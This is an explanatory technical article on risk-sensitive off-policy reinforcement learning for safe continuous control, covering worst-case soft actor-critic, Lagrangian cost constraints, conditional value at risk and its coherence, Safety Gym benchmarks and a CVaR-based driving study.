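# Worst-case soft actor-critic and other risk-sensitive off-policy methods for safe continuous control

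## Background: learning to control under a cost limit

Worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC) is a reinforcement learning algorithm for machines, mostly simulated robots so far, that have to do a task while keeping some measure of harm below a limit. In reinforcement learning, a controller, called a policy, improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards actions that earn more of it. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) builds on soft actor-critic, an existing algorithm. Its main change from the methods it started from is to limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average harm over only the worst outcomes, say the worst 10%, instead of the average harm over all outcomes. Most of the rest of the algorithm comes from those older methods.

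### A robot, a goal and a hazard

In continuous control, states and actions are lists of real numbers, such as joint angles, speeds and motor commands. The simplest robot test in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) is a task called StaticEnv. A small robot starts at a random spot on a flat map with one fixed goal and one fixed hazard. It earns reward for getting closer to the goal, plus a bonus for arriving, and incurs a cost of 1 for each step on which it does something unsafe. Plain soft actor-critic, which ignores the cost, takes the shortest path to the goal and incurs an average cost of about 18.5 per episode, well above the paper's limit of 8.

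The standard formal description of such a problem is a constrained Markov decision process. It consists of

- a set of states $s$ and a set of actions $a$;
- transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s, a)$ for the next state;
- a reward $r(s,a)$ and, separately, a cost $c(s,a)$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a cost limit $d$.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Running it from some point onward produces a return and a cost return, here in their discounted forms:

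$$Z_r = \sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t), \qquad Z_c = \sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t).$$

Both are random, because the environment and the policy are. The usual problem is to maximise $\mathbb{E}[Z_r]$ subject to $\mathbb{E}[Z_c] \le d$.

The discount causes a nuisance that comes back throughout this literature. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a cost 100 steps away counts for only 37% of its face value. That keeps learning tractable, but people state limits in undiscounted terms ("25 unsafe steps per episode") and test policies that way too. For an episode of $T$ steps, the 2022 paper by Yang and colleagues converts the limit with

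$$d_\gamma = \frac{1-\gamma^T}{(1-\gamma)\,T}\, d,$$

which turns a limit of 25 over 1,000 steps into a discounted limit of about 2.5. The formula assumes that cost accrues evenly over the episode. The authors admit that this isn't strictly true, since many real episodes incur no cost early on.

### Why the cost stays out of the reward

The obvious shortcut of subtracting a cost penalty from the reward and maximising $r - w c$ for a fixed weight $w$ has two problems, according to Ray, Achiam and Amodei in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. First, a designer who knows the safety requirement cannot tell before training which $w$ will meet it. If $w$ is too small, the robot will be unsafe, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing. Second, a fixed weight does nothing to keep the robot safe during training, even if the final policy is safe.

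The second reason is weaker than it looks, because constrained methods also exceed their limits during training, as the 2022 WCSAC paper acknowledges in its own limitations. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) supports the first reason by showing that the limit alone is not enough to choose the weight on cost. It used hand-set weights for eight simulated tasks, all with a limit of 25. The weights were 0.06 to 0.15 on the navigation tasks and 20 to 30 on the locomotion tasks, because rewards run to tens in the former and thousands in the latter.

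Two groups faced the same choice when teaching a real four-legged robot, Minitaur, to walk. In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) used a blended reward and found that they had to add penalties for pitching too far and for tucking the front legs under the body. In *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020) instead constrained tilt separately, with limits that an engineer can choose by looking at the robot (at most 15 degrees of pitch and 30 degrees of roll).

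Ha and colleagues then compared the two approaches in simulation. The robot fell about 40 times while learning a successful policy with the constraint, and more than 100 times with no safety term. A fixed penalty with the best weight they tried led to fewer falls than the constraint, but a weight a hundred times larger limited the reward. The constraint therefore did not balance reward and safety better than a well-tuned penalty, but it avoided the search for the right weight. On a real robot, each weight tried requires another training run, with its own falls.

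Ray and colleagues consider a more basic objection, that constraints may only move the problem from the reward to the cost function. Somebody has to write the cost function, and a mistake there makes a robot unsafe just as surely as a mistake in the reward. They answer that cost functions can be learned from human feedback, as rewards already are, and that a prohibition such as not hitting a person should transfer between tasks better than a reward for assembling one particular widget. The claim about transfer is a conjecture, as they acknowledge. The experiments on WCSAC and its relatives don't test it, because their tasks come with the cost function already written.

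### Learning from stored experience

On-policy algorithms, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), need fresh data from the current policy for nearly every update. Soft actor-critic is off-policy. It stores every transition $(s, a, r, s')$ in a replay buffer, along with the cost $c$ in the constrained case. Each update draws a random batch from the buffer, including steps that much earlier versions of the policy took. Old data remain usable because, given the state and action, the reward and the next state do not depend on which policy picked the action.

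On a robot, this saves real time and wear on the machine as well as computing time. In an experiment by Haarnoja and colleagues, the Minitaur robot learned to walk within 160,000 steps, or roughly 400 episodes and two hours of real time. They point out that an untrained policy can lose its balance and that enough falls will eventually damage the robot. Ha and colleagues reduced this to about 60,000 steps per policy, which they attribute to updating the networks after every step on the robot. Their robot took over 12 seconds to recover from each fall, longer than the attempt that led to it.

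By reusing past data, the replay buffer reduces the number of interactions the robot needs, so there are fewer occasions for harm. But it doesn't make any single interaction safer, and the robot can learn from its own falls only after they happen.

### Soft actor-critic, step by step

An actor-critic method trains two kinds of network together. The actor is the policy, and a critic predicts the future return of an action in a state. In a "soft" method, the objective adds a bonus for randomness, $\beta\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s))$, to each reward. The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ measures how widely the policy spreads its choices, and $\beta$ is the entropy weight. (Most papers write $\alpha$ for this weight, but here $\alpha$ is the risk level.) The original paper, *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), presents the method as the first off-policy actor-critic algorithm to use such an objective. The bonus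 keeps the policy exploring, and when several actions look equally good, the policy continues to try all of them.

*SACn* (2025) counts five networks in the algorithm: one actor, two critics and two slowly updated copies of the critics. After each batch of new experience, the algorithm draws stored transitions and does the following.

First it computes a target for the critics. It samples a next action $a'$ from the current policy and sets

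$$y = r + \gamma \left( \min_{i=1,2} \bar{Q}_i(s',a') - \beta \log \pi(a' \mid s') \right),$$

where $\bar{Q}_1$ and $\bar{Q}_2$ are the slow copies. Each critic $Q_i$ then takes a gradient step to shrink $\tfrac12 (Q_i(s,a) - y)^2$.

Soft actor-critic uses the lower of two critics' predictions because critics make errors, and training the actor to maximise a single critic's predictions pushes it towards actions which that critic overrates. Two separately trained critics seldom overrate the same action to the same degree, so taking the lower prediction reduces overestimation. Haarnoja and colleagues found that one critic was enough to learn even a 21-dimensional humanoid task, but that two sped up training considerably, especially on hard tasks.

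The target $y$ depends on critics that are themselves changing, which can make training unstable. The slow copies, or target networks, reduce this problem by moving only a small fraction $\tau$ of the way towards the current critics after each update, $\bar\theta \leftarrow \tau\theta + (1-\tau)\bar\theta$. The implementation by Tetteh and Fleming uses $\tau = 0.005$.

Next comes the actor, which takes a gradient step to lower

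$$J_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D},\, a \sim \pi}\left[ \beta \log \pi(a \mid s) - \min_i Q_i(s,a) \right],$$

with $\mathcal{D}$ the replay buffer. The policy computes its action from the state and a random noise vector, so the gradient can run back through the critic and the action into the policy's own parameters. Without limits on the policy's form, the minimum of this loss is a policy with probabilities proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\beta)$. A large $\beta$ flattens it, and as $\beta$ goes to zero it settles on the best action.

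Last, the algorithm adjusts $\beta$. The user sets a minimum entropy, and $\beta$ rises when the policy's average entropy is below that minimum and falls when it is above. This is already a constrained optimisation with an adaptive weight, so a second constraint is easy to add. Haarnoja and colleagues prove that an exact version of the procedure converges to the best policy in its class when the set of actions is finite. The proof doesn't cover the version people use, which has neural networks and continuous actions.

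### Adding the cost: SAC-Lagrangian

SAC-Lagrangian is the method that results, and it serves as the risk-neutral yardstick for WCSAC. It rests on Lagrange's way of turning a constraint into a price. Leaving the entropy term aside, the constrained problem is equivalent to

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \mathbb{E}[Z_r] - \lambda\left(\mathbb{E}[Z_c] - d\right),$$

where $\lambda$ is the safety multiplier. If a policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive and a growing $\lambda$ drives the whole expression towards minus infinity, so no such policy can be the maximum. If the policy is within the limit, the minimising $\lambda$ makes the penalty term zero and only the reward counts. Solving the inner problem exactly for every candidate policy is out of the question. The algorithm alternates small steps instead, one to improve the policy at the current price and one to correct the price.

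For this it needs a cost critic $Q_c(s,a)$, which predicts the expected discounted cost return. It learns much as the reward critics do, with $c$ in place of $r$ and no entropy bonus. Writing $Q_r$ for the reward critic, the actor loss becomes

$$J_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D},\, a \sim \pi}\left[ \beta \log \pi(a \mid s) - Q_r(s,a) + \lambda Q_c(s,a) \right].$$

Suppose a robot can cut across a hazard, with predicted return 10 and predicted cost 4, or go around it, with predicted return 8 and predicted cost 1. Ignoring the entropy term, the loss is lower for the short cut when $10 - 4\lambda > 8 - \lambda$, which means $\lambda < 2/3$. When $\lambda$ is larger than that, the loss is lower for the detour.

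The multiplier finds its level by gradient descent on $J(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}[\lambda(d - Q_c(s,a))]$. The derivative with respect to $\lambda$ is $d - Q_c$, so a descent step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q_c(s,a) - d\right].$$

$\lambda$ increases when the predicted cost is above the limit and decreases when it is below. To keep $\lambda$ positive, the 2022 WCSAC paper computes it as $\log(1 + e^x)$ and adjusts $x$.

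The original algorithm by Ha and colleagues applied its constraint at every time step, which suits a limit on tilt angle. The version relevant here limits the cost of a whole episode. Yang and colleagues describe this generalisation in their 2021 paper, and OpenAI's public code for safe reinforcement learning also used a similar form. Yang and colleagues also note that the entropy bonus can conflict with safety, since random actions near a hazard are risky. They advise setting a low minimum entropy or dropping the requirement.

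The multiplier does not reliably keep cost within the limit. Tetteh and Fleming stress that when neural networks make the predictions, the method does not guarantee that even the average cost will meet the limit. In their test of SAC-Lagrangian on a navigation task with a limit of 25, the final policies from three training runs had a mean undiscounted episode cost of 48. One weakness is that the update rule relies on predicted cost, so if the cost critic's estimate is too low, $\lambda$ falls while the robot keeps running into things. Still, adaptive multipliers are a serious baseline. Ray and colleagues were surprised to find that Constrained Policy Optimization, an on-policy method that recalculates its penalty from scratch at each update, did poorly on their benchmark compared with the Lagrangian methods.

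### From an average to a distribution

An ordinary cost critic outputs only the expected cost, so it cannot distinguish a steady cost from a rare, large one with the same mean. For example, two actions may have the same predicted reward, but one always leads to a cost of 4, while the other leads to a cost of 40 one time in ten and no cost otherwise. $Q_c$ equals 4 for both, so no value of $\lambda$ makes SAC-Lagrangian rank the steady one higher.

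Distributional reinforcement learning predicts the whole distribution of the return. Applied to cost, its basic equation is the distributional Bellman equation:

$$Z_c(s,a) \overset{D}{=} c(s,a) + \gamma Z_c(s',a'), \qquad s' \sim p(\cdot \mid s,a),\; a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s').$$

The $D$ over the equals sign means that the two sides have the same distribution, though they may differ on any given draw. To build a training target, one takes the predicted distribution at the next state and action, scales it by $\gamma$, and shifts it by the cost just incurred. Training on many sampled transitions mixes these targets over the possible next states. Taking the expectation of both sides recovers the equation for $Q_c$. The critic now has to match a distribution, which requires a way to represent one (the first WCSAC used a Gaussian) and a measure of the distance between two of them.

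The spread of $Z_c$ represents only aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the environment and in the policy's own choices that more data won't remove. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so the critic's output is unreliable in states unlike those the robot has visited. The two are easy to confuse because a distributional critic is itself a network with errors. In an unfamiliar state, it can output a narrow distribution around zero cost and be badly wrong. The 2022 paper by Yang and colleagues bases its risk measure on aleatoric uncertainty and leaves epistemic uncertainty to future work, as a possible route to safety during training. A common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to measure how much several critics disagree, which Tetteh and Fleming do with three reward critics and three cost critics.

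Randomness from the policy can also disappear between training and testing. Soft actor-critic trains with sampled actions, but evaluations often use the mean action. The cost critic has then learned to predict costs for a noisier policy than the one being tested.

### The benchmark tasks

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a suite of simulated tasks for measuring how well agents respect safety constraints while they learn. Its main benchmark has 18 environments, in which a robot moves about a flat map and senses nearby objects with simulated lidar. The robot has to reach a marked position in Goal tasks and press the correct one of several buttons in Button tasks. Depending on the task, the map also contains hazards (areas to avoid), vases (fragile objects) and gremlins (moving objects). Each environment's name combines the robot, task and level. PointGoal1, for example, is the simple Point robot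 on the Goal task at level 1, while CarButton1 has a car-like robot with more complicated controls. The layout changes at random with every episode, so memorising a path does not help.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) provides a unified benchmark that includes navigation tasks of this kind and speed-limited locomotion tasks. In the locomotion tasks, simulated bodies learn to run. HalfCheetah and Walker2d have two legs, Hopper has one and Ant has four. Each time step above a set speed incurs a cost of 1. The threshold applies to forward speed for the first three bodies and to speed in any horizontal direction for Ant.

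In both families the usual limit is a total undiscounted cost of 25 over an episode of up to 1,000 steps. If each violation costs 1, the robot can be in violation for up to 2.5% of a full-length episode. In Safety-Gymnasium navigation, a single step can cost more than 1 because the robot incurs a separate cost for each rule it is breaking at that moment. Limits also vary between published comparisons. For example, Tetteh and Fleming mention a modified set of navigation tasks with 400 steps and a limit of 10, which is also 2.5% of the episode length.

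Reward and safety conflict in different ways in the two families. A runner controls its own speed and can in principle earn a high reward while staying just under the speed threshold. A robot on a crowded map may have hazards between itself and the goal, and the easiest way for it to keep its cost low is to stop moving toward the goal.

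## Conditional value at risk and what a limit on it allows

A policy can have a low average cost and still, on rare occasions, incur a large one. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy that incurs no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, well within the usual limit of 25.

CVaR at level α is the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes. Suppose a policy runs for 100 episodes, of which ten cost 100 each and the rest cost 0. The worst 10% all cost 100, so CVaR at α = 0.1 is 100. The worst 50% are the ten costly episodes and forty with zero cost, so CVaR at α = 0.5 is 20. At α = 1, CVaR is the mean over all episodes, which is 10. The policy therefore meets a limit of 25 at α = 1 and α = 0.5, but exceeds it at α = 0.1.

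### Definition by quantiles

Let $C$ be the undiscounted cost return of an episode, and $F_C(z)$ the probability that it is at most $z$. The quantile function $F_C^{-1}(u)$ is the smallest $z$ for which $F_C(z) \ge u$. The value at risk (VaR) and the CVaR are then

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C) = F_C^{-1}(1-\alpha), \qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F_C^{-1}(u)\,du.$$

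VaR is the cost at which the worst share α begins, and CVaR is the average cost within that share.

Many papers, including the 2021 WCSAC paper by Yang and colleagues, write CVaR more simply as $\mathbb{E}[C \mid C \ge F_C^{-1}(1-\alpha)]$. The two formulas agree for continuous distributions, such as the Gaussian in that paper. They can differ when many episodes have exactly the same cost, which is common here because safety costs are mostly counts of unsafe steps and many episodes have none. In the 90/10 example, VaR is 0 at both α = 0.1 and α = 0.5. Since every episode costs at least 0, the simpler formula gives the plain mean of 10 at both levels, while the correct values are 100 and 20. Replacing "at least" with "more than" in the formula gives 100 at both levels, which is still wrong at α = 0.5.

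The correct rule is to count only enough of the tied episodes to fill the share α, as with the forty free episodes above. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended CVaR to such cases.

### CVaR as a minimum

Three years earlier the same two authors had made CVaR practical to optimise. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, wanted a way to choose investment portfolios, and proved a formula that in the present notation reads

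$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{t}\left\{\, t + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-t)_+\big] \right\}, \qquad (x)_+ = \max(x,0).$$

Here $t$ can be read as a guess at where the tail starts. Raising $t$ slightly increases the first term by the same amount and reduces the second by $P(C>t)/\alpha$ times that amount. The total therefore falls as long as more than a share $\alpha$ of outcomes lie above $t$, so its minimum is at VaR. At that point, the total equals VaR plus the average amount by which outcomes in the tail exceed it, which is CVaR.

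For the 90/10 policy at α = 0.5, the expression is $t + 0.2(100-t)$ for $t$ between 0 and 100. Its minimum is 20, at $t=0$. At α = 0.1 it is $t + (100 - t)$, which equals 100 for every $t$ in that range. Ties between values of $t$ don't affect the minimum, and finding it doesn't require computing VaR first.

An algorithm can also use the formula to search over the decision and $t$ together, replacing the expectation with an average over samples. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed that for portfolios this search reduces to linear programming.

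Sample averages give biased estimates of CVaR. Tetteh and Fleming estimate CVaR at α = 0.1 by averaging the ten highest costs from 100 test episodes. Suppose each episode independently has a 10% chance of a cost of 100 and otherwise has a cost of 0, so the true CVaR is 100. About 45% of such batches contain fewer than ten episodes with a cost of 100, which puts the estimate below 100. The other batches give exactly 100, so the estimate averages about 88.

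### Which way the risk level runs

The number attached to CVaR has opposite meanings in different papers. In the work on WCSAC, α is the share of worst outcomes. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025) call that same share β in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*. In the finance tradition, the number is a confidence level, the share of outcomes below the tail. Rockafellar (2007) follows that tradition in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, a tutorial that covers most of the theory in this area.

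| Work | Symbol | What it counts | Value for the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | α | share in the tail | 0.1 |
| Tetteh and Fleming | α | share in the tail | 0.1 |
| Lee and colleagues | β | share in the tail | 0.1 |
| Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) | β | share below the tail | 0.9 |
| Rockafellar | α | share below the tail | 0.9 |

The 1999 paper also uses α, but for the threshold written $t$ above. The choice of convention matters because, for the 90/10 policy, "CVaR at 0.9" is 100 under the finance convention and about 11 under the other.

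A single paper can use both conventions. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) defines CVaR as the mean above the quantile $1-\alpha$, but computes it from the critic as the mean above the quantile $\alpha$. Rockafellar's tutorial has a similar slip in one formula, discussed below.

### Coherence, and what the alternatives get wrong

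Artzner and colleagues first drew up a list of conditions for a sensible measure of risk in finance. In Rockafellar's version, a measure $R$ that turns a random cost into a single number is coherent if it satisfies the following conditions.

- A cost that is always 10 has risk 10.
- Blending two random costs in fixed proportions gives a risk no higher than the same blend of their risks (convexity).
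- If one cost is never higher than another, its risk is not higher either (monotonicity).
- Doubling every cost doubles the risk.
- If random costs with risk at most 0 come arbitrarily close to some other random cost, that one has risk at most 0 too.

The second and fourth conditions together imply that the risk of a sum is at most the sum of the risks. CVaR satisfies all the conditions, but VaR does not satisfy convexity.

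VaR has the flaw that its value for a whole trip can exceed the sum of its values for the parts. For example, a robot might have to pass through two doorways, each with an independent 8% chance of a collision with a cost of 100. At α = 0.1, each doorway has a VaR of 0, because the robot passes through it without a collision 92% of the time. But it completes the whole trip without a collision only about 85% of the time, so the trip's VaR is 100. CVaR is 80 for each doorway and about 106 for the trip, which is below the sum of 160.

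A limit on VaR is equivalent to a limit on the probability of violation, because $\mathrm{VaR}_{0.1}(C) \le 25$ holds exactly when at most 10% of episodes have a cost above 25. This rule is easy to explain to a regulator or a customer, but it doesn't limit the size of a violation. The 90/10 policy satisfies it, and would still satisfy it if each of its bad episodes had a cost of a million. Rockafellar raises this objection, and also objects that such probabilities often change discontinuously with the decision. In the 90/10 example, VaR is 0 at α = 0.1 and jumps to 100 at any smaller α, while CVaR has no jump there.

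Another common approach penalises spread by limiting the mean plus some multiple of the standard deviation. This breaks monotonicity. Suppose one policy has a cost of exactly 10 in every episode, and another has a cost of 10 in half of its episodes and zero in the rest. The second is at least as safe, because its cost is never above 10. Its mean and standard deviation are both 5, so its mean plus two standard deviations is 15, compared with 10 for the first policy. A limit of 12 would therefore reject the safer policy. A pure variance penalty has the same fault. The tutorial slides *Risk-Averse Decision Making and Control* criticise it for also penalising outcomes that are better than expected. McCarthy and colleagues criticise an earlier safe-learning method for limiting the mean and standard deviation, because that measure is not coherent.

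How much this matters depends on the shape of the cost distribution. For normally distributed losses, CVaR is the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, and the first WCSAC uses this formula. Rockafellar and Uryasev proved in 1999 that, when losses are normal and the requirement on expected return is binding, minimising variance, VaR or CVaR selects the same portfolio. The measures can lead to different choices when costs are skewed, as they are for a robot that is usually safe but occasionally gets stuck in a hazard.

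### "Worst-case" means a tail average

In the 2021 WCSAC paper, a policy counts as safe if its CVaR is within the limit, so "worst-case" means the average over the worst share α of outcomes. One of the paper's variants uses α = 0.9, which averages over the worst nine tenths of all outcomes. Despite its name, WCSAC doesn't give or aim at a guarantee about the worst possible outcome.

A limit on the true worst case would forbid any episode, however improbable, from exceeding $d$. The worst case is also a coherent risk measure, and CVaR approaches it as α goes to 0. But Rockafellar warns that there may be no decision that meets such a limit. This problem is acute for soft actor-critic because its usual policy gives every action some chance of being chosen. When the policy samples its actions, its true worst case is the result of the worst possible sequence of actions.

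The term "worst-case" fits CVaR in one sense. Rockafellar shows that every coherent risk measure is the highest expected cost over some set of alternative probabilities. For CVaR, the set contains every reweighting that makes no outcome more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely as before. (The tutorial prints $1/\alpha$ although its own α is the confidence level, for which the bound should be $1/(1-\alpha)$.) At α = 0.5, the bad episodes in the 90/10 example can become twice as frequent, 20% instead of 10%, and the expected cost is then 20. A CVaR limit at 0.5 therefore still limits expected cost if accidents become up to twice as common as in training. It offers no protection against an accident that had no chance of happening in training, because the reweighting cannot raise a probability of zero.

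A CVaR limit of $d$ keeps the proportion of episodes whose cost exceeds $d$ below α, because if a share α or more exceeded $d$, the average of the worst α would exceed it too. The limit also restricts how often large costs can occur. With $d = 25$, α = 0.1 and no negative costs, the worst tenth of episodes can contribute at most 2.5 to the overall mean, so at most 2.5% of episodes can have a cost of 100 and at most 0.25% can have a cost of 1,000. A limit of 25 on the mean allows ten times as many of each.

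Lowering the limit on mean cost by that factor of ten can give the same protection more simply. When all the cost falls within the worst share α of episodes, as it does for the 90/10 policy at α = 0.1, CVaR is the mean divided by α. For such policies, a CVaR limit of 25 at α = 0.1 is equivalent to a mean limit of 2.5, which can be stated without a distributional critic. The stricter mean limit guarantees the CVaR limit for any nonnegative cost, but it may be far too strict. A policy with a cost of 20 in every episode has an acceptable CVaR of 20, but its mean is eight times the lowered limit. A CVaR limit is useful when some cost is routine and the designer is worried about the rare excess.

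### A two-step example

The 2021 WCSAC paper contains a toy problem small enough to solve by hand. It has two states, $a$ and $b$, and an episode lasts two steps. At each step the agent can move, which earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1, or stay, with no reward or cost. The cost limit is 1.95, so one move is within the limit but two exceed it.

Yang and colleagues consider a policy that moves with probability 0.9 each time. Moving now has an expected cost of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, which is within the limit. But the agent makes both moves, and exceeds the limit, in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of episodes. Mild risk aversion would not prevent this. The worst 90% of episodes consist of the 81% that cost 2 and another 9% that cost 1, so their average cost, the CVaR at α = 0.9, is also 1.9.

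The best return under a CVaR limit takes only a few lines to find, for undiscounted episodes that start in $a$. Let $q$ be the probability of two moves. If $q$ were α or more, the worst share α would contain nothing but 2s, which breaks the limit. So $q$ is smaller than α, and suppose that the agent moves exactly once in all other episodes. Then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{2q + (\alpha - q)}{\alpha} = 1 + \frac{q}{\alpha} \le 1.95 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q \le 0.95\,\alpha,$$

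and the mean return is $1 + q$, at most $1 + 0.95\alpha$. The agent reaches it by always moving in $a$ and moving in $b$ with probability $0.95\alpha$. It cannot do better by staying put for some whole episodes. That would make room for a larger $q$ only if those zeros reached into the tail, and then every episode outside the tail would earn nothing, leaving a return of at most $1.95\alpha$.

The table adds two other kinds of limit for comparison.

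| Limit | Best mean return | Probability of exceeding 1.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost at most 1.95 (α = 1) | 1.95 | 0.95 |
| CVaR at α = 0.5 at most 1.95 | 1.475 | 0.475 |
| CVaR at α = 0.1 at most 1.95 | 1.095 | 0.095 |
| At most 10% of episodes above 1.95 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| No episode above 1.95 | 1 | 0 |

In this example, lowering α from 1 to 0.1 reduces the return by 44%. Lowering α can never increase the best return in any problem, because CVaR can only rise as α shrinks, so a smaller α can remove policies from the permitted set but can't add any. McCarthy and colleagues attribute the conservatism of risk-averse agents to this shrinking set. The size of the loss is specific to the example, where every unit of reward brings a unit of cost. The loss could be small if there were a safe detour to the same reward.

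Episodes can also still exceed the limit. Even at α = 0.1, the best policy exceeds it in nearly one episode in ten, which the CVaR limit allows because the excess is only 0.05. If the second move cost 20 instead of 1, the CVaR limit would allow it in fewer than 0.5% of episodes, while the probability limit would still allow it in 10%.

### Two wider families

CVaR ignores everything outside the tail. A policy that costs 100 in every episode has the same CVaR at α = 0.1 as the 90/10 policy, though hardly anyone would be indifferent between them. Spectral risk measures avoid this by weighting all the quantiles:

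$$R_\sigma(C) = \int_0^1 F_C^{-1}(u)\,\sigma(u)\,du,$$

where the weight $\sigma$ is nonnegative, never decreases with $u$, and integrates to 1. A constant weight gives the mean. A weight of 0 up to $1-\alpha$ and $1/\alpha$ beyond it gives CVaR. Mixtures are possible too, and Rockafellar notes that they stay coherent. Half the mean plus half the CVaR at 0.1 comes to 55 for the 90/10 policy and 100 for the policy that always costs 100.

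Optimized certainty equivalents, which Lee and colleagues take from Ben-Tal and Teboulle, start instead from the minimisation formula and replace its penalty on overshoot by a more general function $g$:

$$\rho_g(C) = \inf_t \left\{\, t + \mathbb{E}\big[g(C-t)\big] \right\}.$$

Setting $g(x) = (x)_+/\alpha$ recovers CVaR. With $g(x) = b\,(e^{x/b}-1)$ for a positive constant $b$, the minimisation gives $b \log \mathbb{E}[e^{C/b}]$, a smooth measure that depends on every outcome and most strongly on the largest. It fails the doubling condition, so Rockafellar calls it coherent only in an extended sense. With $b = 20$, the 90/10 policy has a risk of about 55, and doubling all its costs raises that to about 154. A designer who uses this measure therefore has to choose $b$ to suit the units of cost.

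This form is useful in reinforcement learning because fixing $t$ leaves only an ordinary expectation, which lets Lee and colleagues wrap their method around standard algorithms such as PPO. However, they apply the risk measure to the reward or cost of single time steps rather than to the episode total, which changes what a limit means. Suppose that each unit of cost in the 90/10 example is one unsafe step in an episode of 1,000. Without discounting, 1% of all steps are unsafe, the same share as for a policy with ten unsafe steps in every episode. The two policies therefore have the same per-step CVaR, but at α = 0.1 the CVaR of the episode cost is 100 for the first and 10 for the second.

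## Risk aversion applied to the reward itself

Some methods have no separate cost. They learn the distribution of the reward return $Z_r$ and prefer actions whose bad outcomes are less bad. Bad returns are low ones, so CVaR at risk level α now means the average of the lowest share α of returns, and the agent tries to make it as large as possible:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z_r), \qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z_r) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} F_{Z_r}^{-1}(u)\,du.$$

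At α = 1 this is the ordinary objective. The method has no cost limit and no safety multiplier to adjust during training, so harm matters only to the extent that it lowers the reward.

### Worst Cases Policy Gradients

Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019), in *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, built a method of this kind for simulated driving. It extends deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an off-policy actor-critic algorithm whose actor outputs one definite action and explores by adding noise to it. In the new version, the critic outputs two numbers for each state and action, the mean $Q$ and the variance $\Upsilon$ of the return, and treats the return as Gaussian. (It learns the variance by a recursion similar to the one for the mean.) The CVaR then has a closed form:

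$$\Gamma(s,a,\alpha) = Q(s,a) - \frac{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\sqrt{\Upsilon(s,a)},$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The factor in front of the standard deviation is 0 at α = 1, about 0.80 at α = 0.5 and about 1.75 at α = 0.1. The actor takes gradient steps to increase $\Gamma$. The closed form saves a great deal of computation, because the algorithm needs a CVaR for every sampled transition in every update.

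The paper mistakenly prints the factor as $\phi(\alpha)/\Phi(\alpha)$. For a normal variable, $\phi(z)/\Phi(z)$ is the right factor when the tail is everything below $z$, so replacing $z$ with α gives the CVaR at risk level $\Phi(\alpha)$, which only rises from 0.5 to 0.84 as α goes from 0 to 1. If the code matches the printed formula, a policy labelled α = 0.02 was trained on about the worst half of its returns.

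Both networks also receive α as an input. The algorithm draws a random α for each training episode and holds it fixed until the episode ends. After training, a user can make the policy more cautious or bolder by changing α. Tang and colleagues considered a simpler alternative: train an ordinary policy with a distributional critic, then pick the action with the best tail at each step. They rejected it because the critic's distribution is calculated as if the old policy takes over from the next step, and later actions can undo a cautious one.

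The method has little theoretical support. Tang and colleagues prove that their gradient is correct when the policy and the environment's transitions are both deterministic. The reward is a fixed function of state and action, so under those assumptions the return has no spread and its CVaR equals its mean. The proof therefore doesn't cover the random traffic in their experiments.

### Cautious driving, and not driving

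The two main tasks were a left turn across traffic and a merge onto a highway. The policy controlled only the car's acceleration, while a separate controller steered. The other cars randomly yielded, ignored the learner or sped up. A collision earned a reward of −50 and an unfinished manoeuvre earned 0. A completed manoeuvre earned more the sooner it ended, up to 60 for the turn and 80 for the merge.

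In traffic like that used for training, plain DDPG and the policies with α at 0.3 or below all completed all 100 trials of each task without a collision. Differences appeared when Tang and colleagues made the traffic faster, denser or both. The table gives the range over six such settings, with 100 trials in each. D4PG is a relative of DDPG that learns a return distribution but maximises only its mean.

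| Policy | Left turn: collisions | Left turn: completed | Merge: collisions | Merge: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.02 | 0% | 100% | 0–1% | 1–7% |
| α = 0.1 | 0% | 100% | 0–1% | 5–11% |
| α = 0.3 | 0% | 100% | 0–1% | 43–57% |
| α = 0.6 | 0–3% | 97–100% | 0–2% | 70–94% |
| α = 1 | 15–26% | 74–85% | 8–18% | 76–92% |
| DDPG | 6–20% | 80–94% | 1–5% | 95–99% |
| D4PG | 1–5% | 95–99% | 8–14% | 86–92% |

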